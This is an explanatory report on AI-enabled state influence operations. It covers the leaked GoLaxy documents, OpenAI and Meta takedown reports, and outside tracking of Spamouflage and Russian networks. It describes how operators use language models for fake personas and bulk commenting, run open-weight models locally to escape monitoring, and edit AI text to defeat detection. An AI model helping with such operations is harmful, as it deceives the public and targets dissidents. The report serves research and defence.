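# Vanderbilt's GoLaxy findings and other evidence on AI-enabled state influence operations

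## What the leaked GoLaxy documents show

An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. States run these operations against foreign publics and sometimes against their own, using fake news sites, paid commenters and personas. A persona is an invented online identity, run by a person or software, that passes as a real user. In the best-known example, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election.

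That agency's method needed many people, and they made mistakes. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, described these mistakes in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025), a podcast conversation between Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues. Operators had to play narrowly specified characters, such as a young right-winger or a Black woman of a certain age, and they got the slang wrong. To avoid this, they copied real activists' posts and memes, but the copying also gave them away, as did profile photos stolen from other people's accounts.

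Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, could remove most of these giveaways. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluently in many languages and can produce a thousand versions of a message for little more than the cost of one. Image generators can show the same invented person on holiday or with an invented family. A persona can now reply to people, and an operator who has data about a target can use the model to tailor messages to that person. Operators who don't want an AI company to monitor them can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

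The GoLaxy documents are mostly evidence about output, which is how much an operation produces, and the company was still planning a good part of that output. Reach is how many real people see the output, and effect is any change in what those people believe or do. These need separate measurements because a network can post a million comments that only its own accounts read, and a post with a million real readers may not change anyone's mind.

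### The leak

A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing data company, in 2010. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a trusted colleague sent a link to Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who leads a lab at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. The link led to a set of PDFs in Mandarin. Goldstein does not read Mandarin, so he fed chunks of them to a language model, which he ran locally to avoid sharing the contents with an AI company, and found system diagrams and photographs of members of Congress. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and who told The Record he was initially "very skeptical."

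The two went public in August 2025 with a guest essay in The New York Times, *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. They wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational, sophisticated" and changing how states could manipulate opinion. The newspaper's own news report, *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), was more cautious. Its reporters could not tell from the documents how well GoLaxy's campaigns had worked, or whether the technology could do all the company promised. Vanderbilt released the documents in stages and put all 399 pages online in September. Goldstein and Benson explain in *The GoLaxy Documents* that this was done so outsiders could examine the evidence directly.

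GoLaxy denied to The New York Times that it had built a bot network, worked on Hong Kong or elections, or had any affiliation with a government body. But after the newspaper asked for comment, the company began deleting references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein and Benson saw a whole section on government relations disappear.

The documents are very probably genuine. They appear to come from an employee angry about pay and working conditions, and much of the archive is too mundane to be worth forging, such as database fields, rules for pop-up windows, and a 2020 sales table that assigns 42 million yuan of security business to five salespeople, three of whom the company had yet to hire. Other sources also support the connection to the state. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese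 intelligence and internal security agencies. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists the Communist Party's cyberspace offices in Qinghai and Tibet among its customers, along with "A Unit", a name that military and intelligence buyers often use to hide their identity in procurement records. It is less clear whether the government directly controls GoLaxy. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that it does, though the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places the company in a wider industry of private firms that help the party shape opinion on social media.

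### How the Smart Propaganda System was supposed to work

GoLaxy's main product for this work is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Two scripts for presentations to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe it most clearly. Both treat Hong Kong's national security law, which Beijing imposed in June 2020, as recent, so they probably date from about that year.

GoLaxy says in the scripts that GoPro first collects material from eight million sources, including newspapers and messaging apps, covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. The software then sorts this material by the day's political events and identifies which side each outlet and account is on.

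It then looks for targets. The example in the scripts combines the security law with a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. From 9.66 million Twitter users it was monitoring, and 180,000 users in Hong Kong, the team says it picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets. Press coverage often cites the 180,000 accounts, but the targets were a small part of that pool. Goldstein and Benson wrote of "dynamic psychological profiles" that capture a person's emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. In the scripts, the team does promise to chart people's behaviour and political leanings, but an internal progress note describes simpler profiles. By then the team had found about 170,000 accounts that probably belonged to Hong Kong users, and the profile it was building for each consisted of account details plus sex,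 age, occupation, location and education, the kind of data a marketing firm would hold.

GoPro can help a human writer by continuing a passage, suggesting source material, rewording a draft into several versions with the same meaning, and assembling longer texts. The scripts also recommend looking for divisions on the other side, and give the example of quoting Elon Musk's remarks on China's handling of Covid against Western critics.

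The accounts that post the material need to look like they belong to real people. In a set of sales slides, GoLaxy describes software for "raising" accounts on a dozen platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, LINE and Reddit. Each invented person has a nationality, language, time zone, interests, social role and political leaning, and the software schedules activity to match. It uses different routines for new accounts and for accounts that a platform has just released from restrictions.

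A central console then makes the accounts post, comment and repost in bulk. According to the scripts, there were "several hundred" accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. Under rules from November 2020, several bots could publish the same message at once, but no bot could repeat a message within four hours. Each bot also had to sit idle for five minutes after posting, which the engineers wanted to extend to ten. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few IP addresses, the network addresses from which its accounts seemed to connect.

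The last step is response, in which GoPro is supposed to answer hostile posts quickly and measure the results. The scripts list scientific assessment among the technical problems the team has solved, but they contain no data on how many people saw a post or what they thought of it.

The team told the Academy's leaders that it had taken only the first step of a long march, and that about fifty researchers were working without any state project funding. In its plan for 2021, the team put off finding a core group of users until 2022 and 2023, and listed one person under the heading of raising accounts.

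### Work done, data held and things hoped for

Public accounts of GoLaxy focus mostly on two campaigns, the earlier of which was in Hong Kong in 2020. Goldstein and Benson say that GoLaxy used an "army of fake profiles" to correct what it regarded as lies about the security law. The scripts support something like this. They describe rebutting targets once the system has found them, and they list the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao office, the Ministry of State Security and military units as already using parts of the technology. But the army was a few hundred bots at most. In an undated set of planning slides about Hong Kong's legislative election, the team still intends to raise "a batch of accounts" and to have people, helped by algorithms, post reasonable-sounding comments under anti-China accounts. The team also complains in the slides that it lacks special data and real situations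 to work on. GoLaxy was probably active in Hong Kong, but on a small scale and with a good deal of manual labour.

Whatever GoLaxy did there cannot be evidence about today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 was open mainly to selected researchers, ChatGPT was two years away, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not release its R1 model until January 2025. According to the Times, most of the GoLaxy papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The link to DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's website. Goldstein told Rozenshtein and colleagues in October 2025 that the papers show "traditional neural network type architectures", and that he and Benson extrapolated the move to generative AI from the partnerships GoLaxy advertised online. This matters because, according to their essay, GoLaxy stands out for combining generative AI with personal data. Goldstein and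 Benson also acknowledge in the essay that the documents contain no examples of an AI persona in conversation with anyone.

The second campaign is Taiwan's election of January 2024. The main evidence is a weekly report on Taiwanese online opinion, dated 1 December 2023, in which GoLaxy's analysts counted 634,448 posts and reactions and tracked how the three presidential tickets were faring. The report ends with advice, including a recommendation to mobilise a "net army" against the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's line that its main rival was selling Taiwan out to China. GoLaxy was therefore recommending an influence operation to someone, but the Times could not establish whether anybody carried it out or whether GoLaxy wrote or posted any of it. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing wanted to weaken, kept the presidency, and former officials and experts disagree about whether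 the Chinese effort achieved anything.

The claims about data are better supported, at least for Taiwan. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that studies Chinese information operations, published an analysis of the archive in March 2026. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the group found 170 detailed files on politicians, entries on 75 political parties that include each party's attitude toward China, and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, a number close to Taiwan's population.

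Published counts of the Americans in the documents conflict. Goldstein and Benson give at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The Times reports 117 current and former members, with those listed all Republicans, plus 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. Defense One calls the 117 "sitting" lawmakers. The Online Citizen, describing the Doublethink analysis, says the database covers all members of the 117th Congress, more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. The 117th Congress sat from 2021 to early 2023, so some readers of the documents have probably mistaken its number for a count of members, or the reverse. Whether the documents cover 117 members or more than 500 remains unresolved.

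The Times found no indication in the documents of how detailed the American files were or what GoLaxy did with them, and former officials told its reporters that they had seen no GoLaxy operation in the United States. One document, from March 2024, specifies a monitoring system with a template for following the US presidential election. The designers planned to take results from the ABC News website, campaign finance data from the Federal Election Commission and biographies from Wikidata. The system's specified functions are search, charts, analysis and reports, and none is for posting content.

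Other parts of the archive describe work GoLaxy hoped to do. One research proposal is to create fake user profiles with the same tastes as real users, so that social platforms' recommendation algorithms would push chosen items to those users. The proposal is a list of problems still to solve. Another project involved at least 100 virtual characters who would chat in Mandarin, Hoklo and English across ten scripted situations. The Online Citizen describes these characters as planned, whereas the Taipei Times, covering the same analysis, says GoLaxy created them. Readers of the archive have made this mistake of treating plans as completed work more than once.

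### Looking for GoLaxy outside its own files

Doublethink Lab published the only link between the leaked documents and live accounts. It identified four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran. Two of them had followers or friends who were GoLaxy engineers named and pictured in the documents. Doublethink Lab also found a client list that includes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. These findings are good evidence that GoLaxy ran fake accounts and had customers for them, although four accounts are very few.

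In January 2026 Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, said that Chinese party, intelligence and military bodies had directed at least two firms, GoLaxy and Meiya Pico, to collect data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders for targeted propaganda, according to *China Employs 'Government-Civilian Partnership' in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* (Fang, 2026). The bureau also counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, but did not attribute them to GoLaxy (Taipei Times, 2026). Its accusation closely matches the leaked documents, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the documents had already been public for months and neither news report gives the basis for the bureau's finding.

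Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, had looked for the kind of campaign the papers describe and not found it. In *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025), Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote for the firm that the GoLaxy papers suggest operators are striving for sophisticated, large-scale AI campaigns, but "we have not yet observed compelling evidence of a campaign of this nature." Graphika kept finding cheaply made, sloppy material instead. A defender of the Vanderbilt reading can fairly reply that good personas escape detection, but the lack of observations still isn't evidence that the campaign exists. A few hundred bots with too few IP addresses could also go unnoticed because they were unimportant.

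Benson and Goldstein's position has shifted a little. In August 2025 Benson said in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* that cost, scale and human labour no longer limited the reach of propaganda. Two months later, in the conversation with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Goldstein thought that "we're still in the early days", and said of a persona designed for every individual, at enormous scale, "That's what's coming." The hosts' summary lists "the fundamental challenges of measuring effectiveness" among the conversation's themes. The essay stated that GoLaxy worked with top intelligence and military bodies "according to the documents". In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write instead that the firm "claims to have worked" for them, but they still present the manipulation of targets through AI personas as something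 the files revealed.

### What a contractor's papers can prove

The GoLaxy documents can be compared with a Russian case, Doppelgänger. This operation copies the websites of real news outlets, including The Washington Post and Fox News, and fills the copies with pro-Russian articles. Meta and the US Treasury have linked it to the Russian government and to Russian companies, including a contractor called the Social Design Agency, whose internal files also leaked. Anyone could inspect the fake sites online, and the US Justice Department published examples in a 2024 affidavit, so readers don't have to rely on the contractor's word that the operation existed.

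Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar who read the agency's leaked files, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that its managers exaggerated their results to the officials who paid them. He argued that they even presented Western exposure of the campaign as a sign that it was working. Judging from outside the agency, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say that Doppelgänger made some convincing fake sites but failed to attract significant engagement (likes, shares, comments and other visible reactions) before US authorities detected it. Its articles often got no response from real users outside communities that already supported the Kremlin.

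A contractor's files can be good evidence of who its customers were, what data it held and which methods it was building, but they are poor evidence that any of it worked, because the people writing them want the next contract. The GoLaxy scripts are a request for money and support, so they should be read with the same caution. Even so, they contain only one claim of success for GoPro, that it had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments". Those departments are part of the Chinese government and used the system.

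## What OpenAI and Meta found on their own services

GoLaxy's files show what a contractor told potential clients. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have records of what operators did on their services. Both companies look for state influence operations, ban the accounts and publish reports on their findings.

OpenAI's investigators can read a user's prompts, uploaded documents and ChatGPT's replies. They can't see where any of this text goes next, so they search the public internet for the same words. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Russian case in which investigators found exact matches on X and Telegram for many generated comments. Some operators make matching harder by editing the text. A Ghanaian news site ran one ChatGPT article from which somebody had removed the long dashes that many readers take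 as a sign of AI, leaving a garbled sentence. A match shows that a text was published, but not who put it there. In the Russian case, OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them.

Meta can see how an operation distributes its material, including which accounts run a Facebook Page, where they seem to log in from, how many other accounts follow them, and what they paid for advertisements and in which currency. It doesn't see the drafts, and it acknowledges in its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it can see the problem only as it exists on its own services. OpenAI and Meta therefore pass each other leads. Neither can tell whether readers believed anything, and Meta's follower counts may include accounts that belong to the operation.

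### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates many of its cases on a six-step scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo was then at Graphika and later investigated influence operations for Meta and OpenAI. The scale rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond its own accounts:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or across several platforms within one community.
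3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms, but mainstream media don't pick it up.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people, such as politicians, repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. This makes the scale practical, but it mostly measures reach, and only roughly. One article planted on a small news site is enough for Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a network with a million subscribers can stay in Category Three.

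### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's most detailed Chinese case, also from February 2026, concerns a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, in which operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and complain to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts while posing as foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, attack US tariffs to draw attention away from China, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

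At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered all of the six topics except Inner Mongolia, so the unit had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The user named a hashtag in the report, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI searched for it. From late October it had appeared in small quantities on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, next to memes on the topics in the plan. Almost nobody saw these posts. By 28 November, no video on a YouTube channel using the hashtag had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI was looking at what remained. The deleted posts may have drawn more views, though they had very little time to do so.

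The user also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". According to one draft, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images, and that they focused on models they ran on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm the teams' use of these models, and the headcount also comes only from the user.

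There is firmer evidence for a link to Spamouflage, a large pro-China network of accounts that hide who runs them. In 2023, Meta attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The ChatGPT user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. A site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024 has those exact words as its logo.

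In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. A post with 50 genuine replies would have missed that threshold. But an operation's own accounts can also supply shares and comments, so some of the posts that passed it may have had no real audience. People reporting to superiors usually want their numbers to look good, so a figure this poor is fairly believable.

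These reports and the GoLaxy papers describe similar methods, including profiling targets and running fake accounts in bulk. The police teams' trials of DeepSeek also make GoLaxy's advertised use of it a little more plausible. GoLaxy's team claimed success without giving audience figures, while the police user reported poor ones. If the user's numbers are right, Chinese police were still assigning hundreds of people to this work, which fits poorly with Benson's view that human labour is no longer a limit. OpenAI did not connect the user with GoLaxy.

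### Harassment as a separate effect

Much of the programme was meant to silence particular critics of the Communist Party. Reach is the wrong measure for that purpose, because a threat works if one person reads it. *The Breakout Scale* handles such cases badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but is limited for those that don't.

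OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to public evidence. The user said that operators had posted abuse at Hui Bo, a critic on X, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also said they had created dozens of accounts that looked like Hui's. On 29 November 2025, Hui's account was under restriction, and a search for his name brought up the imitations. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had filed the complaints, so it could not say that they caused the restriction.

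In another case, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a matching rumour of his death in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary that August. OpenAI could not attribute the account to a specific operation.

Outsiders cannot check the user's other claims. The user said operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Operators also reportedly forged US county court documents to get a social media account removed, though they didn't follow through on that attempt. The user also reported that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI wrote that such claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological harassment around them.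 But Hui was still active at the end of November, as was Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li whom the user also named as a target.

So harassment quite plausibly had more effect than the memes about Takaichi, but it is much less clear that AI had anything to do with that effect. The user mentioned AI-generated screenshots as fake evidence for some complaints, but most of the tactics (abusive replies, false reports, posters near relatives' homes) depend more on people than on a language model.

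### Data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more Chinese operations, one of which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, the same kind of business as GoLaxy. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. They took material from a real regional newspaper and posted the comments and comics on X beside links to genuine news stories. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks.

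The same team uploaded a plan for Facebook similar to what GoLaxy described for "raising" accounts. It recommended creating believable personas with daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and handling each account separately so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination. OpenAI did not give the campaign a category, but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

Users in the other operation, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons of President Trump that criticised US tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and the prompts contained vocabulary typical of China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. X accounts connected to the operation falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most posts got little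 or no engagement, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category One.

One of its X accounts had also shared images from an operation that wrote English posts about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea. OpenAI exposed that operation in *Operation "Nine-emdash Line"* (2025). OpenAI considered the overlap too limited to prove a connection.

OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits from a report that ties criticism of them to Beijing. Its assessment that the campaigns reached few people is credible partly because it goes against that interest. But OpenAI also gave these two unsuccessful operations a report of their own and framed them as a threat to "democratic AI", which is consistent with that interest. The operations are no reason to doubt people who object to their electricity bills, and OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and that the operators were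 exploiting concerns Americans already had.

### Russian operations and borrowed audiences

The February report also contains something close to a natural experiment. In the operation OpenAI named "Fish Food", people connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, used one prompt to generate seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

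All the tweets came from the same model and the same prompt, so the quality of the AI can't explain much of that gap. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely cause. Six tweets are a small sample, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. Rybar already had an audience, including about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, and used ChatGPT to produce text for it. OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category Three. One user also drafted proposals for covert political interference in Africa, and the most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried them out.

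In the "No Bell" operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics, including one that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to annoy Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and the author photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg.

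The operation did poorly on Facebook. The largest Page that OpenAI mentions had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because of the news sites. Meta, which had tipped off OpenAI, points to outside reports that Russian entities paid for placement in African outlets. If they paid for placement in this case, the rating reflects that spending more than how persuasive the writing was.

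OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes another operation of this type, which promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI had both generated and copied text to examine. Of the 36 institute articles it reviewed, 34 came from elsewhere online, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026). The institute also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

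### Meta's networks

Meta still publishes its threat reports, but now every six months instead of every quarter. In 2025 it released two reports on that year's activity, the *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) and the *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). It released another in March 2026, followed by the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) on 27 August. According to Social Media Today, Meta had removed 39 covert networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China between 2017 and the end of 2024. By August 2026, the totals had risen to 53, 41 and 14.

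The table gives the main Chinese and Russian cases from the two 2026 reports. "Removed" combines Facebook accounts, Pages and Instagram accounts.

| Network and target | Report | Removed | Followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese network, Taiwan | March | 178 | 93,000 | $15,000 |
| Russian network, sub-Saharan Africa ("No Bell") | March | 66 | 30,000 | $7,000 |
| Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, about 20 countries | March | 221 | 238,000 on Facebook, 36,000 on Instagram | $49,000 |
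| Freelancers in France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, France and Africa | August | 38 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |
| ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked body, Armenia and its diaspora | August | 51 | 9,600 on Facebook, 10,400 on Instagram | Not given |
| International Burke Institute, mainly France | August | 24 | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |

The Chinese network ran Pages such as Taiwan Gossip Net, which claimed to belong to Taiwanese volunteers and invited people to send in anonymous complaints about public life. Its 93,000 followers are a far larger audience than any OpenAI found for the Takaichi campaign. Meta does not name the organisation behind it or mention any use of AI. The August report describes no new Chinese network.

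By August, every network Meta described used generative AI in some form, so AI use alone can't explain why one had 184,200 followers and another had a few hundred. The Burke Institute had some of the most elaborate personas, with invented analysts who appeared in matching AI-made photographs and videos. The freelancers built their much larger following with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then showed those followers political posts.

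From late 2024, Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that clones news sites, mostly tried to run crude image advertisements, which Meta says it usually blocked before anybody saw them. The activity stopped for over a month in early 2026 and resumed in March with Hungary's election as a target. The Social Design Agency, the contractor whose files leaked, ran smaller campaigns alongside Doppelgänger, including one with 21 accounts and Pages and about 1,300 followers.

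The closest match in Meta's reports to the automated commenting that GoLaxy promised is an Israeli influence-for-hire network that Meta also exposed in August. The operators connected software to an AI company's model and used fake accounts to mass-produce relevant comments under the network's own posts. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, but Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts in the network, which existed partly to make the main ones look popular. The engagement is therefore weak evidence of real readership.

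An Iranian network that posed as Americans is more likely to have reached real people. Its meme accounts, which used some AI-generated content, had about 79,400 Instagram followers. A Meta spokesperson described the network's engagement as "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). None of the journalists and politicians the network approached agreed to collaborate.

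Meta played down AI's effect at the end of 2024, after a year of major elections. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around the major votes. He added that covert networks had made only incremental gains from generative AI. That judgement is now out of date on how widely operators use the technology. But AI content may still be a small share of what people see, since a network counts as using AI in the 2026 figure even if it only generated a profile photograph.

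### What the companies miss

OpenAI can see an operator's activity only if the operator uses ChatGPT. Someone who downloads DeepSeek or Qwen leaves no record with OpenAI and probably none with the model's developer. OpenAI learned of the "cyber special operations" because one user asked for help wording reports. None of the campaign material it then found online appeared to come from its own models, so without that user's requests it might have missed the Takaichi campaign.

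Operators also spread their work across several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes this as increasingly common. A Russian operation that OpenAI called "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In such cases, OpenAI can see the prompts but has to search for the resulting videos.

Both companies can report only the operations they catch. Meta says it still finds networks through their behaviour and technical traces, however convincing the AI content is, but its figures would not include a network that left no such traces. Meta also has an interest in showing that its defences work, and outsiders can't check its claim that Doppelgänger's advertisements rarely reach anyone.

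Meta can see posts on its services whichever model wrote them, including some that OpenAI would miss. This would have helped little in the Takaichi case, because the posts OpenAI traced were on X, Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube, none of which Meta owns.

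## What outside researchers found by tracking Chinese and Russian networks

Researchers outside the platforms use public data, so they can follow one campaign across X, Pixiv and YouTube. Some work for companies that sell monitoring, such as Graphika, and others for universities or government agencies. They can't see an operator's prompts or login records, so they have to infer which accounts belong together.

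### How outsiders connect accounts

Another monitoring company, Alethea, used the same method to trace an influence campaign about fentanyl in *Pharmaflage* (2026). Alethea began with 34 X accounts and 40 posts that blamed American drug makers and India, rather than China, for US overdose deaths. Fourteen of the posts had identical text across different accounts, and most of the accounts dated from March and April 2026. Alethea then searched for reused images and found three more X accounts with another 253 posts. It also found matching material on Bluesky, Medium, Blogspot and YouTube.

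The posts went up between 8 am and 6 pm Beijing time, nearly all on weekdays, with a dip at lunchtime. At least 15 contained the phrase "Capital is bloodthirsty", a literal translation from Chinese. Each clue could be innocent on its own, since real activists copy each other's slogans and Taipei, Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone. Together, the clues are hard to explain as coincidence, but they are better evidence of where the operators worked than of who paid them.

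Reposting patterns also expose fake accounts. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) describes accounts posing as Americans that kept resharing each other's posts. When one of them started an X community called "NO WAR", 11 of its 25 members were among the 15 X accounts Graphika was tracking. Another fake account, supposedly run by a journalism student, once posted in Chinese about a utility bill.

Websites leave more technical evidence. Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes 43 domains that posed as The New York Times, the Guardian and other outlets. Graphika found technical links between these domains and two Chinese companies that Google had already connected to a pro-China campaign.

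DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that even platforms' technical records did not always establish who ran a network or whether the Chinese government directed it. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, many of them using data that platforms provided.

### Spamouflage from 2019 to 2026

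Outside researchers have followed Spamouflage longer than any other network. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, described its hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, which attacked Hong Kong's protesters in Chinese. They judged the network prolific but "ultimately low-impact", and later researchers have mostly agreed.

By 2020 some of the network's YouTube accounts had computer-generated faces as profile pictures. A reverse image search can't trace these faces to a real person, as it can with stolen photos. In 2021 Graphika reported that the network's content had measurable reach for the first time, including among influencers in Latin America, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. There is no sign that the generated faces contributed much to that reach.

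The operators then tried synthetic presenters. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes two clips from late 2022 by a made-up outlet, Wolf News. The presenters were so lifelike that Graphika's analysts first took them for paid actors, but the analysts then found the same two faces promoting a freight broker and an Indian consultancy. The presenters were stock avatars from Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Using avatars meant the operators didn't have to hire or film anyone, but the scripts were full of grammatical errors and no video got more than 300 views.

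In August 2023, Meta linked Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement and removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages. The network continued to operate, and before the 2024 US election some of its operators developed more elaborate personas. They presented one X account first as a New York military veteran, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old Florida influencer with a news brand called Harlan Report. For a while, the account's profile picture was a face, probably AI-generated, that had also appeared in a Spamouflage video.

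The American personas drew little attention, except for one Harlan Report video on TikTok that mocked Joe Biden and reached 1.5 million views. The Harlan Report videos were mostly captioned footage from real American news outlets, so AI probably contributed little to that video's reach. Recorded Future (2024), a security company that calls the network Empire Dragon, found very little organic engagement that summer despite the network's thousands of accounts and other assets.

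Graphika's Jack Stubbs, speaking to CyberScoop, attributed this to the language barrier and to Spamouflage's operators having learned their trade "in a completely closed information environment." A language model can correct their English, but it is less clear that it can give them a feel for what Americans find funny or share with friends.

Research from 2026 found similar results. Most posts in the fentanyl campaign had no likes or replies and only tens of views. Alethea argues that the network was building up material for search engines to index and for larger actors, such as Chinese state media, to amplify later, rather than seeking engagement. This is possible but hard to test, because both low and high engagement would be consistent with it.

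*Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) reports that in June and July 2026 the network circulated doctored flyers for events critical of the Chinese Communist Party, including one by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and protests by pro-Tibet and Uyghur organisations. This newer tactic doesn't need a large audience, because false details on a flyer only have to mislead the few people who planned to attend.

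*Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes another network besides Spamouflage, with more than 330 inauthentic accounts, probably connected to China, that attacked the United States and Sanae Takaichi.

### "Cheap Tricks" and the effect of AI on quality

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would make influence operations larger, more persuasive and harder to discover. In *Cheap Tricks*, published nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared such predictions with nine documented operations: four pro-China, four pro-Russia and one pro-India. They used a standard framework to sort the cases by actor, behaviour and content, and checked where each operation used AI.

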